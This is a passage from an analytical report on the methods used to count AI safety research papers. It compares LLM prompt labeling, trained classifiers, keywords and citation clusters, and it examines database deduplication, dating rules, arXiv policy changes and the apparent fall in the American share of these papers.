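To count papers with a language model, an analyst writes the definition into a prompt, sends the model each paper's title and abstract, and records the label it returns. The Tracker and Silva's study both use this method. The prompt serves as the inclusion rule, so critics can read the exact rule, change any clause they dislike, and run the count again. They can't do this with ETO's classifier, because its 83 functions only approximate the written definition. But the same prompt can produce different counts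 with different models, and small changes to the prompt can change the count a great deal.

Toney-Wails and colleagues measured both effects on the simpler question of whether a paper is about AI. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 5,000 papers and GPT-4 up to 2,500, and compared the answers with the arXiv subject tags. They tried nine prompts, addressing the model as a reader, a researcher or an expert, with three versions for each role. The first version only asked for a label. The second added that some papers may be in scientific fields close to AI, and that the model should choose "AI" only if confident. The third also had clearer wording.

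| Version of the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76–79% | 91% |
| With the warning about doubtful papers | 91% | 92–94% |
| With the warning and clearer wording | 92% | 92–94% |

Assigning the model a role in the prompt made almost no difference, but warning it about doubtful papers improved GPT-3.5 Turbo by 12 to 15 percentage points, which suggests it had been labeling too many papers as AI. In a small field, an instruction like this can substantially change the total, so the rule for doubtful papers is part of the definition. ETO told its annotators to leave out unclear cases, while Silva kept them in the first pass to check again.

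These accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem. Only 16% of the papers in the full arXiv dataset were about AI, so if the test sample had the same mix, a program that always answered "not AI" would have been 84% accurate, which is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain prompt. For a field that makes up 3% of papers, a program that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate. Precision and recall are therefore much more informative for AI safety.

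The choice of model also affected accuracy more on some topics than on others. With the best prompt, GPT-4 correctly labeled 89% of papers on multi-agent systems, while GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly labeled 67%. For machine learning papers, the figures were 99% and 89%. An analyst who switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 would therefore count more multi-agent papers even if no more had been published.

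Toney-Wails and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did so well partly because it had memorized arXiv papers and their tags during training. If so, it would do worse on papers published later. They also asked the models for a probability with each label, which could in principle let an analyst choose how strict to be. Most probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.2, and GPT-4 typically gave 0.95 even for papers it had correctly rejected, perhaps because it was reporting its confidence in the label rather than the paper's relevance to AI.

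### Training a classifier on a model's labels

Running a language model on hundreds of millions of papers is expensive, so an analyst may have it label a sample and then train a cheaper classifier on those labels. Toney-Wails and colleagues did this with about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex, a large open index of research. On the 13 AI conferences, the new classifier correctly labeled 82% of papers, compared with 73% for the one trained on arXiv tags.

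They take this as evidence that language models can supply useful training labels. The test measures only recall, though, because it treats every paper at those conferences as an AI paper. A classifier that labeled everything as AI would have scored 100%. Recall improved, but the new classifier may also flag more papers unrelated to AI. On a general sample, its precision was 70%, measured against GPT's own labels.

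### CSET's tests on other topics

CSET and ETO now use a language model to label papers for some topics in the Almanac, but not for AI safety. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) describe a method that uses two prompts. With the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarizes a paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence. With the second, it uses that sentence to classify the paper as being about developing large language models, designing or making chips, or neither.

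They tested the results against hand-labeled random samples. For comparison, the table includes their cybersecurity classifier, trained on arXiv tags.

| Topic | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing large language models | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and manufacturing | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity | Trained classifier | 80% | 75% |

Because these scores come from random samples, they are a better guide to the whole literature than ETO's scores for AI safety. However, the perfect recall may be based on very few papers, since a random sample contains few about developing language models. Aiken and colleagues also needed far fewer hand-labeled papers than they would have needed to train a classifier.

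The method could well do worse on safety. It is usually plain from the text that a paper is about making chips, but whether a paper is about safety often depends on its purpose. A one-sentence summary might leave out that purpose, or include a line about safety that serves only to motivate an ordinary result. Newer models are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but they still can't recover a purpose that is missing from the abstract.

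### Agreement between people and models on safety papers

The most direct evidence on safety papers comes from Roytburg and Miller, whose annotators agreed with their language model on more than 90% of the decisions they checked. ETO's two groups of people agreed on only 75%, but this doesn't show the model is more reliable than people. Roytburg and Miller's model decided whether a paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which is a different and possibly easier question than ETO's. People checking a model's answers may also agree more readily than people who label papers from scratch.

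Models seem to have about as much trouble with borderline papers as people do. Silva's two models had a kappa of 0.46 at the second stage, close to the rough figure of 0.4 for ETO's annotators. If the definition doesn't settle these cases, a better model will apply it more consistently but won't determine where the boundary should be.

Replacing the model between yearly updates can make a change in the labels look like a change in the field. An analyst can avoid this by relabeling every year's papers with the new model. Publishing the old and new labels for the same papers also lets readers measure the effect of the switch.

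## Running several methods on the same papers

ETO's count and the Tracker's differ in corpus, definition and method, so comparing their totals can't show how much the method matters. To isolate its effect, an analyst has to use several methods to look for the same subject in one set of papers, then check which papers each method finds. CSET researchers have done this for AI research as a whole, and there are similar tests in other fields. Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind for AI safety, although much of the data for it is public.

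### CSET's test of four methods

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, looked for AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward. The publications came from CSET's merged corpus, and each had at least one citation link to another. They tried four methods:

- a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms
- "fields of study", an automatic system that compares a paper's text with descriptions of each academic field
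- a classifier trained on the subject tags that authors choose for their arXiv preprints
- research clusters, counting every paper in a cluster if most of the cluster seemed to be about AI

Nobody knows which of the 72.6 million publications are about AI, so Schoeberl and colleagues measured the methods' accuracy on two smaller collections. The first was 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nearly all of which an ideal method would flag. The second was arXiv, where tags show which preprints count as AI.

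| Method | Papers found | Found by no other method | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Recall at AI conferences | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 28% | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 22% | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 23% | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 10% | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

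### Similar totals, different papers

Fields of study and the classifier have only 56% of their papers in common, even though their totals differ by just 8,145 papers, or 0.3%. Each method found about 1.2 million papers that the other missed.

About 5 million papers turned up in at least one of the four searches. Of these, 2.6 million turned up in two or more, so nearly half turned up in only one. All four methods found 595,000, or roughly one in eight.

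A method that finds more papers can still have worse coverage. The keyword search found 44% more papers than the clusters, but it missed half of the papers at the leading AI conferences, while the clusters missed a quarter.

The choice of method has less effect on countries' shares. China's share ranges from 35% to 44%, while the American share is 13% or 14% with every method. China's share is always between 2.7 and 3.4 times the American one. Language probably explains part of the variation in China's share. The keyword list includes Chinese terms, and 26% of the papers it matched had a title or abstract in Chinese. This compares with 19% for the classifier, which processes only English text, and 16% for the clusters.

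### The classifier's advantage

Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for papers in English, and it scored best on both collections, but it had an advantage in each test. On arXiv, the researchers tested it on preprints it hadn't seen, but it had been trained on the same kind of tags it had to predict. It had therefore learned how arXiv authors use those tags, while the keyword search had not. In the conference test, many of the papers were also in the classifier's training data.

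The clusters shared some of this advantage, because CSET used an older arXiv-trained classifier to decide which clusters were about AI. The new classifier flagged 70% of the cluster papers, which is weaker independent confirmation for the same reason.

The classifier would probably still beat keywords in a fairer test. In the later experiment by Toney-Wails and colleagues, a similar classifier found 73% of papers from 13 AI conferences, well above the 50% for keywords here. But the classifier might not beat the clusters, which found 76%.

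The tags also reflect a definition of AI, since CSET counted six arXiv categories as AI and left out others, including information retrieval (the study of search engines and similar systems). Yet "information retrieval" is on the keyword list. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) reports that 58% of preprints with information retrieval as their main category had none of the six AI tags. The keyword search's measured precision therefore falls when it finds papers the list was meant to capture. Some of the measured difference between methods is a difference in definition, even in a test designed to hold the subject fixed.

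The same problem arises whenever a study treats one method's results as correct. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared a keyword search with a language model that read full papers. Both methods flagged 8,692 papers as related to AI, and the keyword search alone flagged another 2,254. The study lists those 2,254 as false positives, which is correct only if the model was right about them.

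### The same keywords three years later

Dunham and colleagues ran an earlier version of the arXiv test on preprints from 2010 through 2019. Their keyword search had 76% precision and 43% recall, compared with 79% and 62% in the 2023 test.

The keywords had barely changed. The 2023 list has four more English terms, but each contains a phrase that was already on the list, as "convolutional neural network" contains "neural network", so none should match additional papers. The software may have matched the terms differently, but it is more likely that the preprints changed. The earlier test supports this, because the keywords did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote the list, and steadily worse on older ones.

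This is direct evidence that a fixed keyword list can exaggerate a field's growth, and a safety query could easily have the same fault.

### Overlap in other fields

Researchers usually report overlap as the Jaccard index:

overlap = papers that both methods found ÷ papers that either method found

If two methods each find 100 papers and have 50 in common, they find 150 different papers in total, and the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. By this measure, the pairs of methods in CSET's test overlap by 26% to 39%.

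Low overlap between methods is normal. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents, and no two overlapped by more than about 20%. Only 10,859 patents, a little over 1% of the total, appeared in all four sets of results. *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications* (2022) tested four searches for research on climate action and found overlaps of 13% to 29%.

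The climate study also shows how to compare counts from different databases. For each paper that only one search found, it checked whether the other search's database contained the paper. It attributed the difference to coverage if the paper was missing from that database, and to method if it was there. Two of the searches had 56,043 papers in common. Differences in method alone accounted for another 79,613 papers that only the first search found and 97,018 that only the second found.

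The choice of method can also change what a field appears to be about. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* used two keyword strategies and two citation strategies to find work combining neuroscience and computer science. The strategies found fairly similar numbers of papers, from 12,991 to 17,410, but the overlaps between them ranged from 3% to 54%. Papers on depression made up about 20% of the results from one keyword strategy and 2% of those from the citation strategies. Machine learning algorithms were the largest topic in the results from one citation strategy but were almost absent from the keyword results.

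Keywords did better than citations in that study, the reverse of CSET's result. The citation strategies had a precision of 40% and 54%, against just over 60% for keywords. But those strategies were much simpler than CSET's clusters and used only how often papers in one discipline cited, or were cited by, papers in the other. Whether citations or keywords work better depends on the field and on how carefully someone builds each search.

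### When rankings survive

Nanotechnology is a more reassuring case. Huang, Notten and Rasters (2010), in *Nanoscience and technology publications and patents*, ran six published strategies on a single year of one database, the 2006 articles in the Science Citation Index. The totals differed almost tenfold:

| Strategy | Articles found | Found by no other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten core journals | 9,027 | 35.3% |
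| The single term nano* | 39,889 | – |
| Glänzel's query | 46,177 | 0.6% |
| Noyons's query | 47,002 | 3.6% |
| Porter's query | 57,900 | 11.7% |
| Mogoutov's query | 86,751 | 38.2% |

The four longer queries produced the same top ten countries in the same order. Mogoutov's query found nearly twice as many articles as Glänzel's, but the extra articles came from largely the same countries.

Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement to a core set of keywords that the four queries shared, so the queries don't count as four separate confirmations of the ranking. The same caution applies to the narrow safety counts by Silva and the Tracker.

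The journal lists gave much less stable results. With the ten core journals, China ranked second, as it did with the queries. When Huang and colleagues instead used the ten journals that the queries most often ranked near the top, China fell to fourth, behind Germany and Japan. Counts of AI safety papers at a few selected conferences could be just as sensitive to the choice of conferences, especially in comparisons between countries.

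### What carries over to AI safety

CSET's accuracy scores for its AI classifier don't apply to a safety classifier. The AI classifier works because authors have tagged very many arXiv preprints as AI. arXiv has no safety tag, so ETO had to rely on a few thousand hand-labeled articles. The smaller training set and the vaguer boundary of safety research should both make a safety classifier less accurate than one for AI.

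The finding that methods can produce similar totals while counting different papers almost certainly applies to AI safety too. Methods may well overlap less for safety than for AI, because ETO's own annotators disagreed on a quarter of the articles they both labeled.

Mistakes by ETO's AI filter also affect ETO's safety count. Schoeberl and colleagues give five examples of papers from leading AI conferences that their classifier rejected. One, about an anonymous online marketplace, probably isn't AI research. But another is about releasing data without compromising privacy, and a third is about correcting for selection bias in causal inference. The AI Index counts privacy and causality toward responsible AI, so this kind of error could remove relevant papers before anyone checks whether they are about safety.

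### A partial test on safety papers

The nearest thing to a same-papers test for AI safety is Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller, mentioned earlier. Silva relabeled papers from their study, matching 4,317 by title. The two studies agreed on most of the ethics papers, but Silva labeled only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Overall agreement was 97% at FAccT and 37% at NeurIPS, so the studies differ most at the technical conferences that publish most safety research.

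The comparison starts from the papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it doesn't directly show what they missed. Silva's other figures allow a rough estimate. Silva's first screen put 3,172 papers in the safety class. About 680 of those were among the matched papers, and nearly 80% were not.

Some of those come from the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings, which Roytburg and Miller didn't have. At Silva's average rate for that year, those proceedings would contain about 700 safety candidates. Failed title matches might explain about 200 more. That leaves roughly 1,600 papers, about half of all candidates, that the earlier study missed or rejected, even though it used a broader definition of safety. Silva's first screen deliberately kept doubtful papers, so some of the 1,600 aren't safety research. Still, the earlier search probably missed a lot of safety research.

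This test can't separate method from definition, because Silva changed both.

### Using ETO's open labels

Anyone can now run a better test with ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, a free dataset that adds ETO's labels to the papers in the OpenAlex index. One column records whether ETO's classifier labeled a paper as being about AI safety. ETO uses the same classifier for its own totals.

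The Tracker has published its labels for 55,794 conference papers, along with its prompt. An analyst could find those papers in OpenAlex and compare three sets of labels:

1. ETO's existing labels, which apply the broad definition with a trained classifier.
2. New labels from a language model that has ETO's written definition in its prompt.
3. Labels from the same language model with the Tracker's narrow definition.

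The first and second sets differ only in the method used, and the second and third only in the definition. Suppose the three sets contained 5,000, 4,000 and 2,300 safety papers. The method would account for 1,000 of the 2,700-paper gap between the first and third sets, and the definition for the other 1,700.

Differences in totals can hide much larger disagreements about individual papers. The analyst should therefore also sort the papers by whether both methods flag them, only the classifier does, only the language model does, or neither does. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) sorts patents this way using two AI classifiers. It then checks whether the patents that only one classifier flags resemble the ones that both flag or the ones that neither does. If they resemble the patents that both flag, they are probably real AI patents that the other classifier missed.

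Similarity could be misleading for safety research, because papers on a new safety topic might not look much like the obvious cases that every method finds. It would be more reliable to have people read a random sample from each group without knowing which method flagged which paper.

The sample should include papers that neither method flags. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies* instead pooled the relevant papers from all its samples and measured what share of the pool each strategy had found. It calls this share "pseudo-recall" because the pool leaves out any relevant paper that every strategy missed. If all the strategies miss the same relevant papers, all their scores will be too high.

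ETO's labels cover only papers with a title or abstract in English and, according to CSET's description of the dataset, only work published after 2009. The safety column is blank for papers that didn't pass the AI filter. A blank for a NeurIPS paper usually means that the filter wrongly excluded it, not that the safety classifier rejected it, so the analyst should count blanks separately. There could be many of them, since the AI classifier in CSET's test missed about a fifth of the papers at leading AI conferences. ETO updates the dataset every month, so a published comparison should state which version it used.

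## Preprints, forum posts and changes in the databases

Each corpus has its own rules for which documents to include, when to treat two records as one paper, and which year to assign each paper. These rules get much less attention than definitions of AI safety, but they can change how fast the field seems to grow and probably explain much of an apparent collapse in America's share of the research.

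### What the Merged Academic Corpus admits

ETO builds its Merged Academic Corpus from five sources:

- The Lens, a commercial database of publications and patents
- OpenAlex, the open index described earlier
- Semantic Scholar, another large open index
- arXiv
- Papers with Code, a free platform for machine learning papers and related resources

ETO defines an article as a peer-reviewed paper, a working paper or anything else from a journal, preprint server or similar venue. This includes preprints that have not been peer reviewed, which conference counts leave out. ETO counts a forum post or a report on a company's website only if one of the five sources lists it. It also leaves out unpublished research, which it warns may include a lot of military and commercial work.

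About 51% of the articles have no abstract in any language, and only 41% have one in English. According to the Research Almanac's documentation, ETO keeps any article with an English title or an English abstract, so the safety classifier must classify some articles by their titles alone. Titles often name a technique without its purpose. Missing abstracts are probably less common among recent AI papers, because every arXiv preprint comes with an abstract. If so, the classifier finds a larger share of new safety papers than of old ones, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

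ETO restricted the Almanac to English because it had lost access to many Chinese sources. Losing a Chinese database can still lower China's count, because an article written in Chinese can qualify if it has an English abstract.

The latest two years of data may be incomplete, which would make growth look too slow. For example, ETO's figure of 312% growth from 2018 to 2023 means that it counted 4.12 times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018. If the corpus held all the articles from 2018 but only 90% of those from 2023, the true ratio would be 4.12 ÷ 0.9, or 4.58, and the true growth 358%.

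### When two records are one paper

A typical machine learning paper appears on arXiv, then at a conference, and perhaps later in a journal. Five overlapping sources may hold several records of each version. ETO removes accents, punctuation and spaces from titles and abstracts, then treats two records as the same article if they meet any of three conditions:

1. They match on at least two of these: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications).
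2. They match on one of those, and also on the year or the authors' last names.
3. Their combined titles and abstracts are nearly identical, and they have the same year.

Suppose a team posts a preprint in 2023 and presents it at a conference in 2024. If the title and authors stay the same, the records meet the second condition and ETO counts one article. But if the team renames the paper, rewrites the abstract and adds references, the records may meet none of the conditions. ETO would then count the same research twice, once in each year.

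ETO chose these conditions by testing different versions on pairs of records that people had checked. It acknowledges that the matching works less well when records lack some information or when a title appears in different languages.

The merged record keeps only one venue for each article. If the sources disagree, ETO takes the name that comes last in alphabetical order. A paper listed under both "arXiv" and "NeurIPS" would go under NeurIPS, while one listed under "AAAI" and "arXiv" would go under arXiv. Using this field to separate preprints from conference papers would therefore give results that depend partly on alphabetical order. A quarter of all articles have no venue.

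### Which year a paper belongs to

When versions have different years, ETO uses the earliest. For the general count of AI publications in the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI uses the date of the most recent version. A preprint from November 2023 that reached a conference in July 2024 belongs to 2023 in ETO's count and 2024 in Stanford HAI's. (The AI Index's count of responsible AI papers covers only conference papers, so this should matter much less there.)

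Authors revise papers at different times, so using each one's latest date concentrates them at the recent end of the growth curve. If every date shifted forward by exactly one year, the curve would keep its shape and start later.

Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, ran into this problem when checking whether AI had caused a flood of papers in theoretical high-energy physics. Woit searched arXiv for papers from January of each year, and the total seemed to have nearly doubled. A commenter pointed out that the search used the date of each paper's latest version, so Woit repeated it with the original dates.

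| Date used | January 2025 | January 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 659 | 1,137 | 73% |
| Original submission | 544 | 617 | 13% |

Fowlie (2026) showed with a simulation that this can happen even when nothing is growing. The simulated researchers post about 250 papers every month and revise each one about six months later. A past month contains only the papers revised in that month, because its own new papers moved to later dates when they were revised. The current month also contains its own new papers, which haven't been revised yet. The count therefore climbs to about 500 at the end, although the true rate never changes.

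Stanford HAI counts by year and publishes some months after the year ends, so its error should be smaller than Woit's. That error would still tend to raise the count for the latest year, whereas ETO's missing records lower it. Two groups could therefore count the same research and disagree about whether growth was speeding up.

### arXiv's new rules

Changes at arXiv affect any count that includes preprints. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (October 2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules and said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month.

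More restrictions followed in 2026, and Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, lists two. In January, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers. After the ban, their submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

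Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers count toward the limit (Avasthi, 2026). But the physics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

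arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| March 2026 | more than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

One month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and the total might have risen further without it. The figures also include submissions that moderators reject, so they overstate the number of papers a database could collect.

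### What the rules could do to a trend line

The rule on reviews and position papers could make safety research seem to slow down. Suppose the field produced 1,000 preprints in 2025, including 100 reviews and position papers, and grew by 20% in 2026, to 1,200 preprints, including 120 reviews and position papers. If the rule kept 80 of those 120 off arXiv, the count would be 1,120 and the measured growth 12%. Some of the 80 would appear later, after peer review, and a count that uses the earliest date would put them in a later year than it would have without the rule.

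Under the current rule, arXiv might have required peer review before posting *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The rule would have a smaller effect on ETO's count, because that count ordinarily leaves out research agendas.

AI-written papers, by contrast, raise the count. Gault quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several articles. Splitting a study in three triples its contribution to a bibliometric count without adding any research. If splitting is more common elsewhere in AI, it can also lower safety's share of AI papers.

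The increase has varied widely between arXiv categories. Submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi. But an economist who blogs as paulgp found that postings in machine learning, a separate category, grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. The first figure is for submissions and the second is for posted papers, so rejections may explain some of the gap. Still, an analyst who takes safety papers from only one of these categories could get a very different trend or denominator from one who uses the other.

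None of this has affected ETO's published totals, because they stop at 2024. The first effects will show up when ETO adds data for 2025 and 2026.

### A database built by hand

Counts that include forum posts have mostly come from people inside the field. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors assess safety organizations. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. To be included, a work had to be motivated by the challenge of making such systems safe and "substantively" inform it. Both technical work and work on broader questions about the field qualified.

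The first version of the database tried to be complete only for traditionally formatted research from 2016 to 2020 by organizations with a significant safety focus, which came to about 360 items. Another 570 or so came from earlier years, less traditional formats and other categories that the database covered only in part. The 360 items can support a rough trend for those organizations, but the full 930 can't, because a change from year to year might only reflect where Riedel and Deibel had looked harder.

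The motivation requirement is stricter than anything in ETO's definition. In a discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader suggested adding several papers, including some by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Riedel added them for the time being but called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and expected to drop them at the next review. Riedel thought the same work would have been done even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and stressed that this was not a criticism of its quality.

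This test would exclude much of the robustness research in ETO's total. It is also hard to apply consistently because it requires guessing what researchers would have done under different circumstances. But it addresses the earlier problem of labels that depend on how authors frame their work.

### A decline that wasn't real

In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) expanded Riedel and Deibel's database into a much larger collection by adding papers from other bibliographies and posts from the Alignment Forum. The forum and arXiv were their two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other.

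Posts on the forum had grown quickly since 2012, but the number of arXiv papers seemed to decline after 2020. Kirchner and colleagues were suspicious of the decline. Many of the reading lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them, so the newest papers were missing.

To find those papers, they trained a logistic regression classifier to tell alignment papers from papers that alignment papers cite. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's AI category and kept those that scored at least 75%. With these added, the arXiv count also rose rapidly and no longer showed a decline.

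Anyone who counts from curated lists can make the same mistake, and a less suspicious team might have published the decline as a finding. The correction also has weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues chose the 75% threshold by skimming papers and looking at how the classifier scored Alignment Forum posts, so an arXiv paper was more likely to count if it resembled what one community wrote. This makes sense for a study of that community's field, but it could miss safety research from elsewhere that uses different terms.

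Their results also show which research a count misses if it leaves out the forum. They sorted the collection into five clusters by text similarity. One cluster, which they called alignment foundations, deals with the basic concepts and formal theory of aligned AI. This cluster contained most of the field's seminal work and appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. It also came from comparatively few researchers and had little connection with the more applied clusters.

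Silva found that agent foundations had shrunk to a tiny part of the field by 2025, but this seems less clear because theorists who post their work on a forum would hardly appear in conference papers in any year. Agent foundations' share of conference papers fell, though people may have written just as much about it as before.

### Publications from AI companies

AI companies publish some of their safety research only on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on the website fi-le.net, is a small attempt to count it. The author collected these items:

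| Company | Items | Type | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | Blog posts | 2016–2025 |
| Anthropic | 86 | Blog posts | 2021–2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | Papers in its publications index | 2023–2025 |

The author gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling steadily.

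The results are weak evidence of how much safety research the companies do. Titles are even less informative than abstracts, and rounding the model's probabilities discards its uncertainty. If ten titles each had a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety items would be four, but rounding would give zero. OpenAI's 59 posts average only about six a year, so a few titles can change its curve substantially.

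The share of safety research can fall even as the amount grows. If a company published 8 safety posts out of 10 one year and 16 out of 40 a few years later, its safety output would have doubled while the share fell from 80% to 40%. The author suggests something similar for Anthropic, where capabilities staff may simply have begun to publish more. The author also acknowledges that a front-page blog post is very different from an entry in a paper index, and thinks a count of preprints would be better.

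Counting only indexed articles also produces an odd ranking of companies. In ETO's list of the ten companies with the most AI safety articles from 2019 through 2024, the German engineering company Robert Bosch is eighth with 93, and the Chinese search company Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. ETO's broad definition raises the counts of companies that work on robust sensors and reliable driving, and both labs were small for much of the period. But the corpus also lacks some of the labs' work, such as research published only on their websites.

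### Whether to count posts

The best reason to count forum posts is that important research sometimes appears only there. A count that excludes them is too low overall and also biased against particular topics and organizations. This bias can change over time. If theorists began sending their forum posts to conferences, a conference count would rise even if they did no more research than before.

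There are serious practical reasons to leave posts out. A post may be a book-length report or three paragraphs of speculation, so counting each as one item makes the total nearly meaningless. Most have not been peer reviewed. Authors can rewrite or delete them, so a count repeated a year later may give a different result. Posts also rarely list their authors' employers in a standard way, which makes them hard to assign to countries.

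Duplicates are another problem, because people often publish the same text in several places. One of the researchers on the Kirchner project was halfway through collecting posts from other blogs before realizing the posts were already on the Alignment Forum. Matching a post to a later paper is even harder. The paper may have a new title, more authors and a different abstract, in which case most of ETO's matching conditions would fail.

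On balance, posts are worth counting, but in a separate series from papers. An analyst could set a minimum length, save a copy of each post on a fixed date, and mark those that later became papers. That would show whether theoretical work was shrinking or just appearing in a different place. A combined total would hide this and would depend mostly on how many short posts the analyst included.

### The falling American share

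ETO has published three sets of figures on AI safety research, each covering a six-year period that starts a year later than the last. The American share of articles fell from 40% in the first set to 30% in the second and 21% in the third. For the first two sets, multiplying the share by the total gives an approximate number of American articles. ETO published the number for the third set.

| Period | American articles | American share | American share of top-cited articles | Chinese share |
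|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 12,000 | 40% | 58% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 13,500 | 30% | 44% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 12% |

Top-cited articles are the 10% from each year with the most citations.

This may not mean that the United States is losing its lead in safety research. Neighboring periods share five of their six years, so a real change would have to happen almost entirely in the one year that each new period adds.

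The second drop can't have happened that way. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 removes 2018 and adds 2024. The American count fell by about 1,700, so if nothing else had changed, Americans would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO's current data show American output growing 66% from 2019 to 2024. If that growth was steady, Americans published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024, and would have had to publish about 4,200 in 2018. ETO's earlier totals imply that the whole world published only about 3,300 that year.

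ETO must therefore have removed or reassigned many articles it had credited to the United States. A rough calculation puts the number at about 2,800 for 2018 through 2023, or a fifth of the earlier American total.

ETO's change log records a likely cause. In October 2025, ETO updated its data sources and the model that identifies each author's organization. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the figures for 2019 through 2024, says these changes produced "more accurate author-affiliation metadata". One new year of papers is also unlikely to explain Google's fall in the ranking of organizations, from first for 2018 through 2023 to seventh at best for 2019 through 2024, behind Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

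If the new affiliations are more accurate, the American share of 21% may be closer to the truth than the earlier 40%. But ETO calculates each country's share from a total that includes articles with no known country, which lowers every country's share. The top ten countries have 31,796 articles between them in the latest data. Even if no article had authors from two of these countries, 42% to 45% of all safety articles would have no recorded author in any of them. Some of those articles come from other countries, and the rest have no country information. If a third of all articles had no country information, the American share of the remainder would be about 32%.

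The first drop, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. ETO's total rose by about 15,000 articles, but the American number rose by only about 1,500. If the change in period were the only cause, Americans would have written about one in seven of the safety articles from 2023, after averaging two in five over the previous six years. That drop is too sudden to believe, but the log lists no major change to sources or affiliations between April 2024, when the first figures came out, and October 2025. However, ETO continuously adds records for all years, and the newest articles may have been missing affiliations more often.

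China's share stayed at 12%, although it should have risen if Chinese researchers had displaced American ones. The European share fell from 19% to 18% between the first two sets. Among top-cited articles, China's share fell from 20% to 18% and then 16%. Smaller countries may have gained, but a growing number of articles with no recorded country would produce the same pattern.

Still, some of the American decline is probably real. In the latest release alone, which uses one set of sources and one affiliation model, Chinese safety articles grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024 and Indian ones by 1,481%, against 66% for the United States. If American and Chinese output both grew steadily, the United States went from more than three times as many articles as China in 2019 to about 1.2 times as many in 2024. This comparison could be wrong if affiliations are missing more often for recent American articles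 than for recent Chinese ones.

ETO's public figures can't show how much of the fall from 40% to 21% comes from new research and how much from revised data. All three periods include 2019 through 2022, so ETO could answer much of this question by publishing the American share for those four years as calculated in each release. The research from those years hasn't changed, so any difference between the three shares would have to come from revisions to the data.
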